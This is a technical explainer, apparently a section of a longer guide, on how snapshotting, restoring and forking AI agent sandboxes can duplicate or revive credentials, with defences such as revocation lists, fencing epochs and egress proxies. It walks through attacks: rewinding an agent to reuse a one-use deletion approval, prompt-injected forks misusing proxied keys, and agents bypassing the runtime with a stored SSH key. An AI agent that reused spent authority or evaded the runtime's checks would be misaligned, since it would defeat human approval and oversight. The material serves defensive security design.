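A dishonest user can rewind an agent deliberately. In another scenario from Zheng and colleagues, Alice makes a legitimate request to have her data deleted under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and an employee asks an agent to delete it. A manager approves, which gives the agent a one-use token, and the agent deletes the data. The employee then rewinds the agent to just after the approval and tells it to delete Bob's data instead. If the server accepts the token again, the agent deletes Bob's data too. The approval log mentions only Alice, so somebody would have to compare it with the deletion log to notice.

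The researchers tried this twice against a server that checked only the token's signature, and it worked both times. When the server kept a revocation list, it refused every attempt. Two trials are far too few to estimate a rate, but chance plays little part because a server that checks only signatures will accept any correctly signed token. The trials mainly confirm that a rewound agent will present the token.

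The attack also requires a token that isn't tied to one customer. If the approval system had included Alice's customer number in the signed token, the server could have compared it with the request and refused to delete Bob's data, even without a list. It would still have accepted a second request to delete Alice's data. Repeating a deletion is harmless, but repeating a payment loses money even when it goes to the right person.

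Zheng and colleagues propose a defence, also called ACRFence, in which a proxy between the agent and its tools logs every irreversible call. After a restore, a second language model would compare each new call with the log, disregarding details that normally change, such as request IDs and timestamps:

- If the new call means the same as the logged one, the proxy returns the recorded reply without repeating the action.
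- If the recipient or another important detail has changed, the proxy blocks the call and requires an explicit fork, with a new branch identifier.
- If the call would reuse a spent credential, the proxy informs the agent before it tries.

The team has not built or tested this defence. They acknowledge that the second model could misjudge a call and that an attacker might fool it. Informing the agent would also do little to stop the dishonest employee, who gives the agent its instructions. The server would therefore still need its own list of spent tokens.

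### Restoring the service that issues the tokens

A list of spent tokens doesn't prevent reuse if somebody restores an old version of the list. Vault, HashiCorp's program for storing secrets and issuing tokens, keeps its records in its own database. A Vault token can have a limited number of uses, and Vault lowers the number remaining with every request, according to HashiCorp's *Token authentication*. A snapshot of the database preserves these counts at that moment.

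In 2024, a Vault user filed a bug report about a one-use token spent on creating a snapshot. After a restore, the token reappeared in the database and nobody could revoke it. Vault had probably captured the database before recording the token as spent. Zheng and colleagues cite the report as proof that the problem occurs in production systems. However, it is a single report, and a token that reappears in a database may not work again, so this is weaker evidence than a demonstrated attack.

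Even a restore that works as intended can undo a revocation. In *Performing restore from snapshot invalidates existing auto-unseal recovery keys*, a thread on HashiCorp's forum, a user describes logging in to Vault with a new root token, restoring an older snapshot, and then getting an error with the same token. According to HashiCorp's *Restore a Vault snapshot*, such a root token is only temporary, because the restore overwrites the cluster's state with the snapshot's data. By the same logic, a token that an administrator revoked after the snapshot was taken becomes active again, unless it has since expired. The administrator would have to revoke it again, using a record kept outside Vault's database.

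A restored Vault can also revoke credentials that are still in use. Vault issues credentials for outside systems, such as database passwords, for a limited period and revokes them when that period ends. If an administrator starts a test copy from a production snapshot, the copy has the same list of credentials to revoke. HashiCorp warns that the copy may try to revoke credentials still in use, and tells administrators to isolate it from the network before restoring the snapshot.

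### The record behind a laptop purchase

*When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?* (Zheng, Song and colleagues, August 2026) works out what a system has to remember to make these operations safe. The paper assumes that the agent is untrustworthy and that a trusted runtime, the program that passes on the agent's tool calls, keeps a record the agent can't change.

Their example is an agent buying one laptop for a school. The school's rules allow one approval, payment to one of two suppliers (L or R), and shipment only after payment. The agent saves a checkpoint before it asks for approval, authorises payment to R, and then restores the checkpoint to compare L. The restore returns the agent's workspace to its earlier state but leaves the runtime's log of authorisations unchanged:

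| Step | Runtime's decision | Log afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Reserve the budget | New authorisation | Budget |
| Save the checkpoint | Saves the remaining task | Budget |
| Ask the school for approval | New authorisation | Budget, approval |
| Pay supplier R | New authorisation | Budget, approval, payment to R |
| Restore the checkpoint | Keeps the log | Budget, approval, payment to R |
| Ask for approval again | Reuses the earlier authorisation | Budget, approval, payment to R |
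| Pay supplier L | Refuses, because the rules allow only one payment | Budget, approval, payment to R |

A system that looked only at the restored workspace might ask the school for a second approval, or pay L as well as R.

The runtime decides between a new authorisation and reuse by linking every call *x* to an action *d*. If *D* is the set of actions it has already authorised, the rule is:

```
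d is not in D:  authorise d, add it to D and to the log
d is in D:      reuse the earlier authorisation and leave the log as it is
```

The copied approval therefore counts as the same action if the runtime has linked it to the same *d* as the original. The call's text isn't enough to determine whether the action is the same, because a restored call that reads "approve purchase 42" could be a repeat or a request for a new approval. When the runtime registers a call, it makes the link by converting the request to a standard form and checking whether it already has an action for that form. Calls copied by a restore keep the original's link. In the laptop example, paying L and paying R are different actions, but shipment from either supplier is the same action because the school is buying only one laptop.

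This also handles a model that words its request differently after a restore. The runtime refuses the new request if its standard form doesn't match the one registered for that call. *ACRFence* would have a language model make the same comparison, which takes less preparation, but the model can make mistakes.

The runtime checks a restore before it takes effect, rather than when the agent tries to pay L. A checker lists every order in which the remaining calls could complete the task and removes those that break the rules. It then removes any order that could leave a required result impossible to finish, and repeats this until there are no more such orders. If no order remains, the checker rejects the restore and supplies a proof that there is no safe way to continue. In the example, it would reject the restore if paying L still had to be a possible way to finish the task.

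When the checker accepts a fork, restore or merge, the runtime replaces the authorisation tokens for all remaining calls in one step, so any call the agent prepared with an old token fails. If a call goes through just before the replacement, the checker's decision is out of date and the checker has to check again.

Besides the log of authorisations, the runtime has to keep the links between calls and actions, the task's structure and required results, and the rules for calls that overlap a change. Zheng and colleagues prove that a checker missing any of these sometimes cannot tell a safe change from an unsafe one.

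The researchers proved the core of their theory in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. These proofs show that the checker accepts a change exactly when a safe way to continue exists, and that later tool calls preserve the guarantee. They cover six forms of fork, restore and merge. The paper's appendix extends the theory to calls that have no fixed order and proves the result about missing information, both without Lean.

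This assumes that every tool call passes through the runtime, that the agent can't alter the record, and that a crash never leaves a change half saved. The example agent violates the first assumption because it has an SSH key in a file and could log in to the test server without going through the runtime. The researchers tested the checker on prepared workflows, not on a live agent. It accepted safe changes in at most about 53 milliseconds for tasks with up to 128 possible results.

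### Rechecking permissions at a fork

*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a prototype runtime of the same name. Each permission names a resource and what the agent may do with it, and may have an expiry date or a limited number of uses. A checkpoint includes the permissions the agent held at the time. When someone forks that checkpoint, the runtime compares those permissions with the source agent's current ones and drops any that have expired or been revoked. It also drops every permission with a limited number of uses.

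Suppose a checkpoint saved on Monday includes permission to read a repository, push to it, and deploy once. On Tuesday the developer revokes the permission to push. A fork started from the checkpoint on Wednesday can only read. It doesn't get the deployment permission, even if the original agent hasn't used it, because otherwise each agent could deploy once. If the fork needs to deploy, somebody has to give it a new permission.

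The fork also discards any actions the model had requested that were still pending at the checkpoint. The runtime for the laptop purchase instead lets a copied call reuse an earlier approval, because the reuse can't trigger a second action.

A crash can make it unclear whether an agent has used a permission. For example, a payment service may have received a request even though its reply never arrived. Agent libOS therefore reserves one use of a limited permission before it sends the request. If it can establish that the request was never sent, it restores that use. Otherwise it treats the use as spent and does not automatically repeat the request. This is cautious, but a person may have to approve an action a second time even though it never happened.

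These rules don't prevent every duplicate. Zhang doesn't claim that each action happens exactly once, and states that restoring a checkpoint doesn't reverse outside effects. An agent with unlimited permission to make payments could still pay Bob a second time after a restore by sending another request with a new reference.

Zhang tested the runtime on 33 scripted tasks. With all checks on, none of the 119 effects was unauthorised. When Zhang switched off the check that narrows permissions at forks, one of 120 was. This one case shows the check can matter, but it is too little evidence to estimate how often. Because the tasks were scripted, the test also didn't measure how often a model would try to use a permission it shouldn't have.

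### Where the record has to be

The laptop runtime, Agent libOS and the server with a revocation list all depend on keeping the record of a credential's use or revocation outside the restored state, and on the service checking that record before it acts. For an agent's sandbox, this means keeping the record with the issuer or in a runtime that the agent can't change. But if an administrator restored Agent libOS's database from an old backup, the runtime would lose any revocations made after that backup, as Vault does.

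The test server in the example could easily break this rule. It keeps a file listing the public keys it accepts, and the developer revokes the agent's SSH key by deleting its entry. If the developer later restores the server from a snapshot taken before the deletion, the server accepts the key again, even though nobody has changed the agent.

A service can delete a token from its list of spent tokens once the token has expired, because it would refuse an expired token anyway. If the token has no expiry date, the service has to keep the entry for as long as anyone might restore a snapshot containing the token. If that is a Vercel snapshot with expiry switched off, the service may have to keep the entry indefinitely.

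## Which copies need a new identity?

Two copies can start from the same snapshot for different reasons. If a sandbox crashes and the provider restores it, the developer wants the same agent back, with the same name and unfinished work. If the developer forks the sandbox to try three fixes, the copies will do different things, and somebody may later need to tell them apart or stop one of them. The software inside a copy can't detect whether it was restored or forked, so whoever starts the copy has to decide whether it needs a new identity.

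| Case | Agent's name | What has to change |
|---|---|---|
| Resume in place | Stays the same | Nothing, if no other instance is running |
| Move to another host | Stays the same | The old host loses the right to act |
| Restore after a crash | Stays the same | The old instance loses the right to act, and spent or revoked credentials stay that way |
| Run several copies | Each copy gets its own | Copies that write or spend also need their own credentials |

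### When a virtual machine's generation identifier changes

Microsoft made a similar decision for virtual machines when it specified the VM Generation ID. Berrangé (2018), in *[PATCH v2 06/11] conf*, reproduced Microsoft's list of events during a discussion about adding the identifier to libvirt, a program for managing virtual machines:

| Event | Does the identifier change? |
|---|---|
| Pause and resume | No |
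| Reboot of the machine or its host | No |
| Live migration, which moves a running machine to another host | No |
| Failover within a cluster | No |
| Start from a snapshot | Yes |
| Recovery from a backup | Yes |
| Failover in a disaster-recovery system | Yes |
| Import, copy or clone | Yes |
| Change to the machine's configuration | Unspecified |

Berrangé concluded that the identifier should change only when the machine might repeat something it has already done. That can happen after a restore, which returns the machine to an earlier moment, but not after a live migration, which lets it continue from where it was.

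A machine that crashes may or may not need a new identity, depending on how it is recovered. According to VMware's *Active Directory*, a machine keeps its identifier when VMware's high-availability feature restarts it, but gets a new one when somebody reverts it to a snapshot. The restarted machine boots from its current disk, so it loses what was in memory but keeps its saved work. Microsoft's *Virtualized Domain Controller Deployment and Configuration* warns that the identifier doesn't change if somebody rolls a machine back by copying an old disk file over the current one or by restoring the file with ordinary backup software.

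The identifier marks a generation of the machine rather than naming it. In *Restoring Uniqueness in MicroVM Snapshots*, Brooker and colleagues point out that a microVM restored from a snapshot is effectively still the same microVM, as long as it is certain that nobody will clone it. They treat naming as a separate problem.

Windows domain controllers, the servers that manage a company's accounts, can keep their name while starting a new generation. Each controller numbers its changes, and the others record the highest number they have received from it. Microsoft's *Virtualized Domain Controller Architecture* follows one controller through a restore:

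1. The host takes a snapshot when the controller's latest change is number 100.
2. An administrator adds 100 users, which brings the number to 200. A second controller copies the changes and records that it has everything up to 200.
3. The host restores the snapshot, so the first controller's next change would be number 101 again. The second controller would take it for one it already has.
4. Before saving that change, the first controller finds that its VM Generation ID is different. It keeps its name but adopts a new invocation ID, a label for its series of changes. The second controller has nothing under that label, so it requests everything. It also sends back the 100 users that the first controller lost.

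A cloned controller would also find a different identifier, so the administrator has to distinguish a clone from a restore by putting a file called `DCCloneConfig.xml` on a machine that is meant to be a clone. A copy with the file gets its own name and account. A copy without it keeps the original's identity, as a restored machine would, and Microsoft tells administrators to remove such a copy from the network as soon as possible. Berrangé noted that libvirt, similarly, sometimes couldn't tell an ordinary start from a restore, so the management program above it had to supply the identifier.

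### Migration, replication and forking of AI agents

In *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents*, Zhao and Zhao (2026) define a persistent AI agent as an identity record, a private memory that includes unfinished work, and a "body" of code, prompts and tools. They treat the model, harness, host and chat account as replaceable.

Migration replaces one or more of those parts. The agent keeps its identity, and the old host may not continue as that agent. Replication runs multiple copies of the same checkpoint at once. The replicas share a lineage and an ID, so they need coordination before any of them can safely act as the only continuation. A fork is an independently governed agent with a new identity and its own private state.

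In Zhao and Zhao's software, private state includes credentials, so a fork in their sense would have its own credentials. By this standard, a typical sandbox provider's fork command produces replicas, which become forks only when somebody separates their identities and secrets.

*Beyond Memory* (He and Yu, 2026) warns that a system that treats copying, handing over and restoring as the same "load checkpoint" operation can silently create a second branch or revive an old credential. Its design gives each new branch a fresh identifier. A restore brings back old content but keeps the current permissions and revocations, so it can't bring back a withdrawn right. When He and Yu checked these rules in a simplified model with about 2.8 million reachable states, they found no violations, though the model leaves out failures of real storage systems.

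### How a fencing epoch shuts out the old host

An outside observer cannot easily confirm that an old instance has stopped. Kleppmann (2016), writing about locks shared between servers, points out that a timeout is only a guess that a machine has failed. The machine may have paused, or its request may be delayed in the network, as happened at GitHub, where packets once took about 90 seconds to arrive.

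A fencing epoch is a number that rises each time authority passes to another instance. In Kleppmann's example, two clients write to the same storage service:

| Step | What happens | Highest number the service has recorded |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Host 1 receives authority with number 33, then freezes | None |
| 2 | Its time limit runs out, and host 2 receives authority with number 34 | None |
| 3 | Host 2 sends a write with number 34, and the service accepts it | 34 |
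| 4 | Host 1 wakes up and sends its delayed write with number 33 | 34 |
| 5 | The service refuses the write, because 33 is lower than 34 | 34 |

Host 1 doesn't need to detect that it has lost its authority, because the service does the checking. But if host 1 had resumed between steps 2 and 3, the service would not yet have received a higher number and would have accepted host 1's write. The system can prevent this by sending the new number to the service before host 2 starts work.

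Zhao and Zhao's migration procedure raises the number first:

1. The old host stops accepting work, and the system raises the epoch.
2. The system saves a checkpoint, which can refer to secrets without containing them.
3. It checks the checkpoint and whether the new host has what the agent needs.
4. It connects the new host to its services and credentials.
5. It loads the agent's private state.
6. It verifies the result, acquires a new epoch and resumes the same tasks.

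He and Yu also remove the old writer before activating the new one. For a short time neither can write, so a crash during the switch leaves the agent idle rather than with two active copies.

Zhao and Zhao tested their procedure in a program called Enoch. One agent moved from a laptop to a desktop and back, then changed from Codex to Claude Code and from Slack to Telegram. It kept its identity, memory and 22 earlier task IDs, and its recorded authority number rose from 8 to 14. In a later study with small arithmetic tasks, the researchers exported an agent from each of 14 installations, and all 14 blocked the exported agent from running there again.

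Those refusals came from Enoch's own software on the old installations. Enoch keeps the number in the agent's private state, so restoring a snapshot taken before the export would presumably produce an agent without the block. Slack and Telegram don't check Enoch's epochs. Zhao and Zhao therefore state that their guarantee doesn't cover a detached copy with usable credentials. To stop such a copy, a service must check the epoch, someone must revoke the credentials, or an outside authority must decide which copy may act.

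An epoch alone also can't distinguish two clones. If the host forks an agent whose epoch is 34, both copies send 34 and the service accepts both. A dishonest copy could claim 35 unless the epoch is part of something it can't forge, such as a token signed by the issuer.

### When copies can share a credential

Sharing a login saves the most work when logging in is slow or needs a person. Suppose a developer wants 20 browser agents to read different pages of a web dashboard. Logging in separately could mean entering a password and a confirmation code 20 times for a job that might take two minutes. Tensorlake suggests preparing one Chrome profile and forking it, so all the agents start with its cookies, history and extensions. If the agents are interchangeable, nobody needs to know which one read which page, and the developer would stop all 20 together anyway.

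Software testers have long reused logins across tests. The documentation for Playwright, a tool that controls browsers, recommends logging in once and loading the saved login into each later test. Under its rule for parallel tests, they can share an account if they don't change anything on the server, but otherwise each worker process needs its own account. In Playwright's example, one test checks a settings page while another changes the settings. Separate tokens for the same account wouldn't solve this, because both tests would still use the same settings.

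Sharing a credential can cause problems even when the copies only read. Browserbase, which hosts browsers for agents, advises against using one saved login in several sessions at once, because the website may log them out. A copy meant only to read may also hold a cookie that permits much more, and hidden instructions on a web page could lead it to use those rights. Sharing is much safer when the credential itself is read-only and expires soon after the job ends.

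Kleppmann's test for locks is useful here too. He asks whether a failure would only waste some work, or would corrupt data or cause other serious harm. The developer pays a few cents more if two agents read the same page, but loses the full amount of an invoice if both agents pay it.

The case for separate credentials is strongest for copies that write data, spend money, or may have to be stopped individually. The developer can't predict which fork will go wrong, so each needs a credential that the issuer can revoke without affecting the others.

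Spending limits also need to be divided between copies. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*, describe an agent that may spend 100 units and produces two successors. If each inherits the full limit, the pair can spend 200 without either exceeding its own limit. In their system, a fork retires the original and divides its remaining budget among the new agents. Restoring an earlier version creates a new generation but does not refund what the agent has already spent.

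### A separate name with a shared secret

Sandbox providers already give each copy a name, but a name doesn't authenticate a copy. Suppose the developer names two forks `fix-1` and `fix-2` and leaves the same repository token in both. The Git host checks only the token, so it authenticates both forks as the same identity. If `fix-2` puts the name `fix-1` in its requests, the host can't detect the false name from the token.

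Current products can create a new sandbox or agent without giving it new credentials. For example, a sandbox restored from one of Tensorlake's memory snapshots keeps the old secrets. Claude Code can start a subagent, a helper with its own instructions and none of the main agent's conversation. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), the subagent runs under the main agent's credentials. Its fresh context may help it review the main agent's work independently, but an outside service can't tell the two apart by their credentials.

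Names are still worth having when all the copies are honest, because they make logs easier to read.

### The example agent after a crash and after a fork

In the crash described earlier, the example agent went back to a snapshot from 10:00, before it used its approval token. Suppose that on another day the developer forks the agent so that A, B and C each try a different fix. The two cases call for different treatment of nearly every item:

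| Item | Restore after the crash | Three-way fork |
|---|---|---|
| Repository token | Keep, unless somebody has revoked it | One each, limited to the copy's own branch if the Git host allows this |
| SSH key | Keep | One for each copy that needs the test server |
| OAuth refresh token | Keep if the agent hasn't refreshed since 10:00, otherwise log in again | A separate login for each copy that needs one |
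| Browser cookie | Keep | Share if the copies only read the dashboard and it allows parallel sessions |
| Payment key | Keep, after checking for payments made since 10:00 | One copy only, or separate keys with a divided budget |
| Approval token | Discard, because the agent has spent it | One copy only |
| Session identifier | Keep, with a new generation number beside it | A new one for each copy |

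The first column assumes the provider has confirmed that the old sandbox has stopped. If the provider can't confirm it, the old instance may still be pushing code, and the Git host doesn't check a fencing epoch. The developer then has to replace the credentials, even though only one agent is supposed to exist.

After the fork, A also needs new credentials. B and C have copies of the old ones, so all three can act as A while those remain valid. Zhu and Wang's rule avoids this by retiring the original, so that A continues as one of three new agents. Their prototype also never lets two active agents hold the same permission, so a general permission to push to the repository would have to become three permissions, one for each branch.

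The same logic applies to the payment budget. If the developer allowed $100 and the agent had spent $40 before the fork, the three copies can spend a total of $60. Since the developer will probably keep only one of the three fixes, it may be simplest to give the whole $60 to A and leave B and C without a payment key.

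## Can secrets be kept out of the copied state?

Forks B and C start without a payment key only if the snapshot they start from doesn't contain one. A developer can filter secrets out while saving the snapshot, supply them only after a copy has started, or keep them outside the sandbox in a program that adds them to the agent's requests.

### Leaving secrets out of the snapshot

A toolkit for building AI applications from TanStack, an open-source project, can save an agent's workspace and restore it in a new sandbox. According to TanStack's *What a Snapshot Stores*, the default policy skips `.git`, `node_modules` and anything whose name begins with `.env`, at every depth. `node_modules` contains installed packages, so skipping it mainly saves space, but the other two often contain secrets. A `.env` file typically lists API keys. The `.git` directory holds the repository's history, including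 any password that somebody committed and later deleted, and sometimes stores a token in the remote repository's address.

Changing this list can accidentally let secrets into the snapshot. TanStack's *Pick Which Files to Keep* explains that a custom `exclude` function replaces the default rules instead of adding to them. A developer who writes one to skip a `dist` folder but forgets to copy in the defaults starts saving `.env` files. An `include` function is often safer because it lists what to keep. If it lists only `src`, a key file in any other folder stays out of the snapshot even if nobody knew it was there.

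Forking saves less time when files are left out of the copy. A fork without `node_modules` has to install its packages again, and a fork without `.git` has to fetch the repository before it can push.

To redact secrets in the files that remain, the developer registers each one with the toolkit, which replaces it with zero bytes before hashing or storing the content. If a configuration file contains `Authorization: Bearer s3cret`, the snapshot keeps the line but blanks the secret.

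The documentation doesn't make clear whether redaction also covers the conversation. A TanStack checkpoint includes the full conversation, and the file rules don't apply to it. Tessl's *ai-sandbox*, a registry's copy of TanStack's instructions for coding agents, lists the conversation among the saved data and says that the toolkit redacts resolved secrets before storing "the data", which could include the conversation. But according to TanStack's *Portable Sandbox Snapshots*, a separate persistence component saves the conversation before the snapshot code writes its checkpoint. Redaction at that point would remove secrets from the checkpoint's copy but not from the original.

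The instructions for the persistence component, in Tessl's *ai-persistence*, tell developers never to put a key in a message. The harness strips registered secrets from its error messages, but not keys that nobody registered. The safe assumption is therefore that the toolkit saves conversations unredacted.

The doubt makes no difference for the payment key in the example, because the developer pasted the key without registering it and the filter therefore has no value to match. A fork copies the conversation along with the files, as TanStack's *Branch From a Version* describes, so every fork gets the key.

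Even a registered secret can survive in another form. Suppose the secret is `s3cret` and a tool saves a login for HTTP Basic authentication. This method joins the user name and password with a colon and writes the result in Base64, an encoding that represents any data with 64 ordinary characters:

```
agent:s3cret  →  YWdlbnQ6czNjcmV0
bot:s3cret    →  Ym90OnMzY3JldA==
```

Neither result contains `s3cret`, but anyone can decode both. Adding the encoded secret, `czNjcmV0`, to the filter would catch the first line but miss the second, because Base64 encodes bytes in groups of three and the shorter user name shifts where the secret falls within those groups. Compressing a file also hides the secret from a filter that looks for exact strings.

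A summary may let someone reconstruct a secret that it doesn't quote. When the harness condenses a long conversation, for example, the model might write that the database password is the project's name followed by the year. Other secrets go unregistered because they didn't exist when the developer set up the sandbox. The refresh token and browser cookie in the example arrived when somebody logged in from inside the sandbox.

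File rules also can't filter the memory of running programs. A proposed Linux feature would have done this by wiping marked memory before a snapshot, but it never reached the mainline kernel. Even a filtered snapshot should be protected like a password file. NVIDIA's *Create and Restore Snapshots*, a guide to its agent-sandbox software NemoClaw, tells users to treat snapshot directories as private data.

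### Fetching secrets after a copy starts

A snapshot can't contain a secret that the agent hasn't received yet. AWS has customers replace copied values in the `/run` hook, and they could also use it to fetch a credential from a secret store. AWS's *Best practices for Lambda MicroVMs* recommends checking cached state in a separate `/resume` hook, which would be a natural place to replace an expired token.

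TanStack builds late fetching into its toolkit. As its *Provisioning (Advanced)* explains, the developer's configuration contains references to secrets instead of their values. The toolkit looks up the values and puts them into the sandbox's environment whenever it creates, resumes or restores the sandbox, so a sandbox restored from a month-old snapshot gets the current token. The toolkit also rewrites the configuration files for tool servers on every run, which fills in the values that redaction blanked.

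Firecracker provides a lower-level way to keep secrets out of the copied state. The host can pass data to a microVM through a small metadata store, and snapshots include the store's configuration but not the data in it. After a restore, the host can give each clone different values.

Once the secret arrives, this protection ends. A program that has read a token holds it in memory, and the next memory snapshot copies it. Late fetching therefore works best for a template that the developer prepares before any work begins. When somebody forks an agent in the middle of a task, the token's lifetime has to limit the damage. If the issuer creates a credential at time *t* with lifetime *L*, and the host restores the snapshot at time *r*, the restored copy can use the credential for:

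```
time left = max(0, t + L − r)
```

Suppose the agent receives a 15-minute token and a 90-day key at noon on Monday, and the host takes a snapshot immediately:

| Restored at | Time left on the token | Time left on the key |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 12:00, as an immediate fork | 15 minutes | 90 days |
| Monday 12:10 | 5 minutes | Almost 90 days |
| Tuesday 12:00 | None, because it expired 23 hours and 45 minutes earlier | 89 days |

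Someone who stole the snapshot at a random moment during those 90 days would have a 1 in 8,640 chance of finding the token still valid, but the key would work unless somebody had revoked it.

A short token lifetime gives much less protection against a fork that starts running immediately. At the payment service's limit of 100 requests a minute, a fork stuck in a loop could send 1,500 payments before its 15-minute token expired. Short lifetimes also make the agent depend on the secret store. An eight-hour task needs 32 such tokens in a row, and an outage of more than 15 minutes will stop the agent.

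The service checks a token's expiry against its own clock, so a restored sandbox with the wrong time can't extend the token's life. But a program that relies on the sandbox's clock may keep using an expired token, so it has to fetch a new one when the service rejects the old one.

None of this limits the damage if the snapshot also contains something that can renew the token. A 15-minute access token saved beside a 90-day refresh token gives a thief at least 90 days of access. Similarly, if the agent logs in to the secret store with a password saved in the snapshot, every clone can use that password to fetch new credentials, and the store can't distinguish the clones any better than the Git host could.

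A platform can avoid a stored password by issuing each sandbox an identity token, which the agent exchanges for a short-lived access token. E2B offers short-lived tokens created for each sandbox. Cloudflare's *Dynamic, identity-aware, and secure Sandbox auth* (2026) notes that many services don't support identity tokens, so a platform may have to build its own exchange service.

### Following one request through Cloudflare's proxy

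With an egress proxy, the agent can use a credential without ever receiving it. Cloudflare introduced one for its sandboxes in April 2026. Suppose the example agent's code is on a private Git host at `my-internal-vcs.dev`, the address in Cloudflare's sample code, and the developer has stored a separate token for each sandbox in a Cloudflare database. A request then goes through these steps:

1. A program in the sandbox sends an HTTPS request without a token.
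2. A Cloudflare process on the same machine, but outside the sandbox, intercepts the connection and reads the server's name from the opening message.
3. The process presents a certificate for that name, signed by a certificate authority that Cloudflare created for this sandbox alone. The sandbox trusts the authority, so the process can decrypt the request.
4. The process passes the request to the developer's handler, a short JavaScript function. Cloudflare supplies the sandbox's ID separately, as `ctx.containerId`.
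5. The handler looks up the token stored under that ID, adds it to the request and sends the request to the Git host.
6. The Git host checks the token, and its reply returns through the proxy to the sandbox.

The token never enters the sandbox's files, memory or environment, so no snapshot of the sandbox contains it, even one that saves the whole machine. The sandbox receives the authority's certificate, which is public, but the authority's private key stays in the process outside the sandbox.

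With Cloudflare's proxy, restoring an old snapshot doesn't bring back an old token. According to Cloudflare's *Secure credential injection and dynamic egress policies for Sandboxes* (2026), requests use a new secret as soon as it replaces the old one. If a token is replaced on Tuesday, restoring Monday's memory snapshot at Tensorlake brings back Monday's token, whereas an agent behind Cloudflare's proxy would use Tuesday's.

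### How the proxy identifies a clone

Clones can still share an identity when the token is kept outside the sandbox. Cloudflare's simplest sample adds the same secret to every GitHub request, whichever sandbox sent it. A hundred forks would then act under one identity, and GitHub's log wouldn't show which fork pushed a bad commit. Docker lets a developer store a secret either for all sandboxes or for a particular one.

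Sharing a secret through a proxy is still better than copying it, because the proxy can log each sandbox's requests and refuse one fork while serving the others. In Cloudflare's design, a developer can change the rules for a running sandbox without restarting it, for example to block all its HTTP requests.

If each sandbox has its own token, a fork starts without access. Cloudflare's sample code snapshots one sandbox's disk and starts several others from it, each under a new name. Each fork should therefore have its own ID, and the handler will find no token for that ID until the developer stores one.

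Some proxies rely on a placeholder stored inside the sandbox. At Novita, another sandbox host, an environment variable contains a meaningless value in place of the API key, and the proxy substitutes the real key if the request is going to an approved host. NVIDIA's NemoClaw also uses placeholders. They are convenient because many programs won't run if the variable is empty.

A fork copies the placeholder with everything else. This is harmless if the placeholder only selects which secret the proxy inserts, and the proxy has another way to identify the sandbox. But if the proxy accepts the placeholder as proof of who is calling, the placeholder is itself a bearer token, and the proxy can't distinguish A from B. The fork has then still duplicated a credential, but one for the proxy instead of the Git host.

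A session token for a gateway can cause the same problem. Chalk's *Workload Identity Federation* describes a gateway, a proxy that the agent calls directly. The gateway holds the credentials for outside services, and the agent has only a temporary token. Leaking that token doesn't expose the credentials, and the gateway's log links each call to the workload that made it. But if B has a copy of A's token and the gateway checks nothing else, the log will attribute B's calls to A, and revoking the token will stop both. The damage is still smaller than with a copied credential for an outside service, because the token works only at the gateway and expires soon.

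Cloudflare's handler doesn't need any proof of identity from the sandbox, and Cloudflare calls the local link between the two "authless". The host sets up the network connection for each sandbox it starts, so the proxy can identify a caller by the connection its request arrives on. B can't send anything over A's connection, even with a perfect copy of A's memory.

For this to work, the host has to create a new connection for each clone and record which clone has it. The host can't identify a clone by the IP address or network-card address that the guest reports, because a memory clone may keep the original's addresses.

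### What the proxy can't protect

A proxy can insert a secret only if the secret travels in the request. Kortix, which also runs agents in sandboxes, distinguishes sent secrets, such as passwords and API keys, from computed ones. A program uses a computed secret in a calculation and sends only the result. Amazon's request-signing keys work this way, and so does the example agent's SSH key, which signs a message during login. To keep such a key out of the sandbox, the developer needs a program outside it to do the signing. Cloudflare's handlers process only HTTP and HTTPS, so they wouldn't help with the SSH key anyway.

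Secrets can also enter the sandbox through a service's response. E2B, whose proxy inserts credentials too, warns that the receiving service could return the credential in its response. Some debugging services send back every header they receive. If the proxy added a key to an agent's request to one of these services, the key would end up in the conversation and in every later snapshot. Limiting each key to the hosts that need it makes this much less likely.

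Login replies are a more ordinary case, since they deliver new tokens and cookies to whoever sent the request. A proxy could keep the refresh token and do all the refreshing. This would also prevent the lockouts that occur when two forks refresh the same token, because only the proxy would use it.

Finally, an agent that can't read a key can still misuse it. If hidden instructions on a web page make B try to delete a repository, the proxy will add a valid token to the request. Rules in the proxy can reduce this risk. One of Cloudflare's samples allows only GET requests, which normally read data without changing it. An attacker who controls B can use the key only through B, and loses access when the developer stops the sandbox.

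### DeltaBox's network process

DeltaBox, the research system that forks agents in milliseconds, also moves network connections out of the agent, but for a different reason. Python libraries for calling language models keep connections open and run background threads. If DeltaBox forked these libraries with the agent, the copy would have half-open connections and locks held by threads that no longer existed. Dong and colleagues therefore put the libraries in a separate process, which DeltaBox leaves out when it saves or forks the agent. The agent exchanges short messages with this process through pipes. A request to the model can continue while DeltaBox takes a checkpoint, and the separate process holds the reply until the agent is ready.

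The key for the model service is presumably in the network process, and so outside the forked memory. But this doesn't show that the design keeps secrets safe, which the researchers neither claimed nor tested. The network process runs in the same sandbox as the agent, so a snapshot of the whole virtual machine would include it, and code with enough privileges in that machine could read its memory. A restored agent also inherits its predecessor's pipes, so the network process couldn't detect a new copy from the pipe alone.

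### The seven items under each method

The table covers the case where the developer sets up each method before the agent starts and then forks the agent mid-task. The exclusion column is for a filesystem snapshot, and the other two are for a snapshot of the whole machine.

| Item | Exclusion and redaction | Late fetching with short lifetimes | Egress proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repository token in an environment variable | Absent, unless the host copies it from stored settings | Copied, but expires within minutes | Absent |
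| SSH key on disk | Absent if a rule covers the file | Copied, but stops working if the server accepts only short-lived SSH certificates | Copied, unless a program outside does the signing |
| OAuth refresh token in a file | Absent if a rule covers the file | Absent if the agent fetches only access tokens | Absent if the proxy does the refreshing |
| Browser cookie | Absent if a rule covers the browser profile, but the fork has to log in again | Copied, and valid until the website ends the session | Absent only if the proxy adds the cookie and withholds new ones |
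| API key pasted into the conversation (no method removes it) | Copied | Copied | Copied |
| One-use approval token in memory | Absent | Copied if it arrived before the fork | Absent if the proxy holds it and counts its uses |
| Session identifier (no method removes it) | Copied | Copied | Copied |

The copied session identifier only muddles the logs until somebody replaces it.

The pasted payment key is a more serious problem. A proxy could stop the forks from using it inside their sandboxes by substituting a different key in every request to the payment service, but the original would still be in every transcript and would work for anyone who read it there. The developer therefore has to revoke it and supply the replacement another way. TanStack's harness, for example, can ask the user for a secret as a special kind of question, and the log then records the answer only as `[secret]`, according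 to Tessl's copy of the instructions.

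## How can a fork be given new credentials safely?

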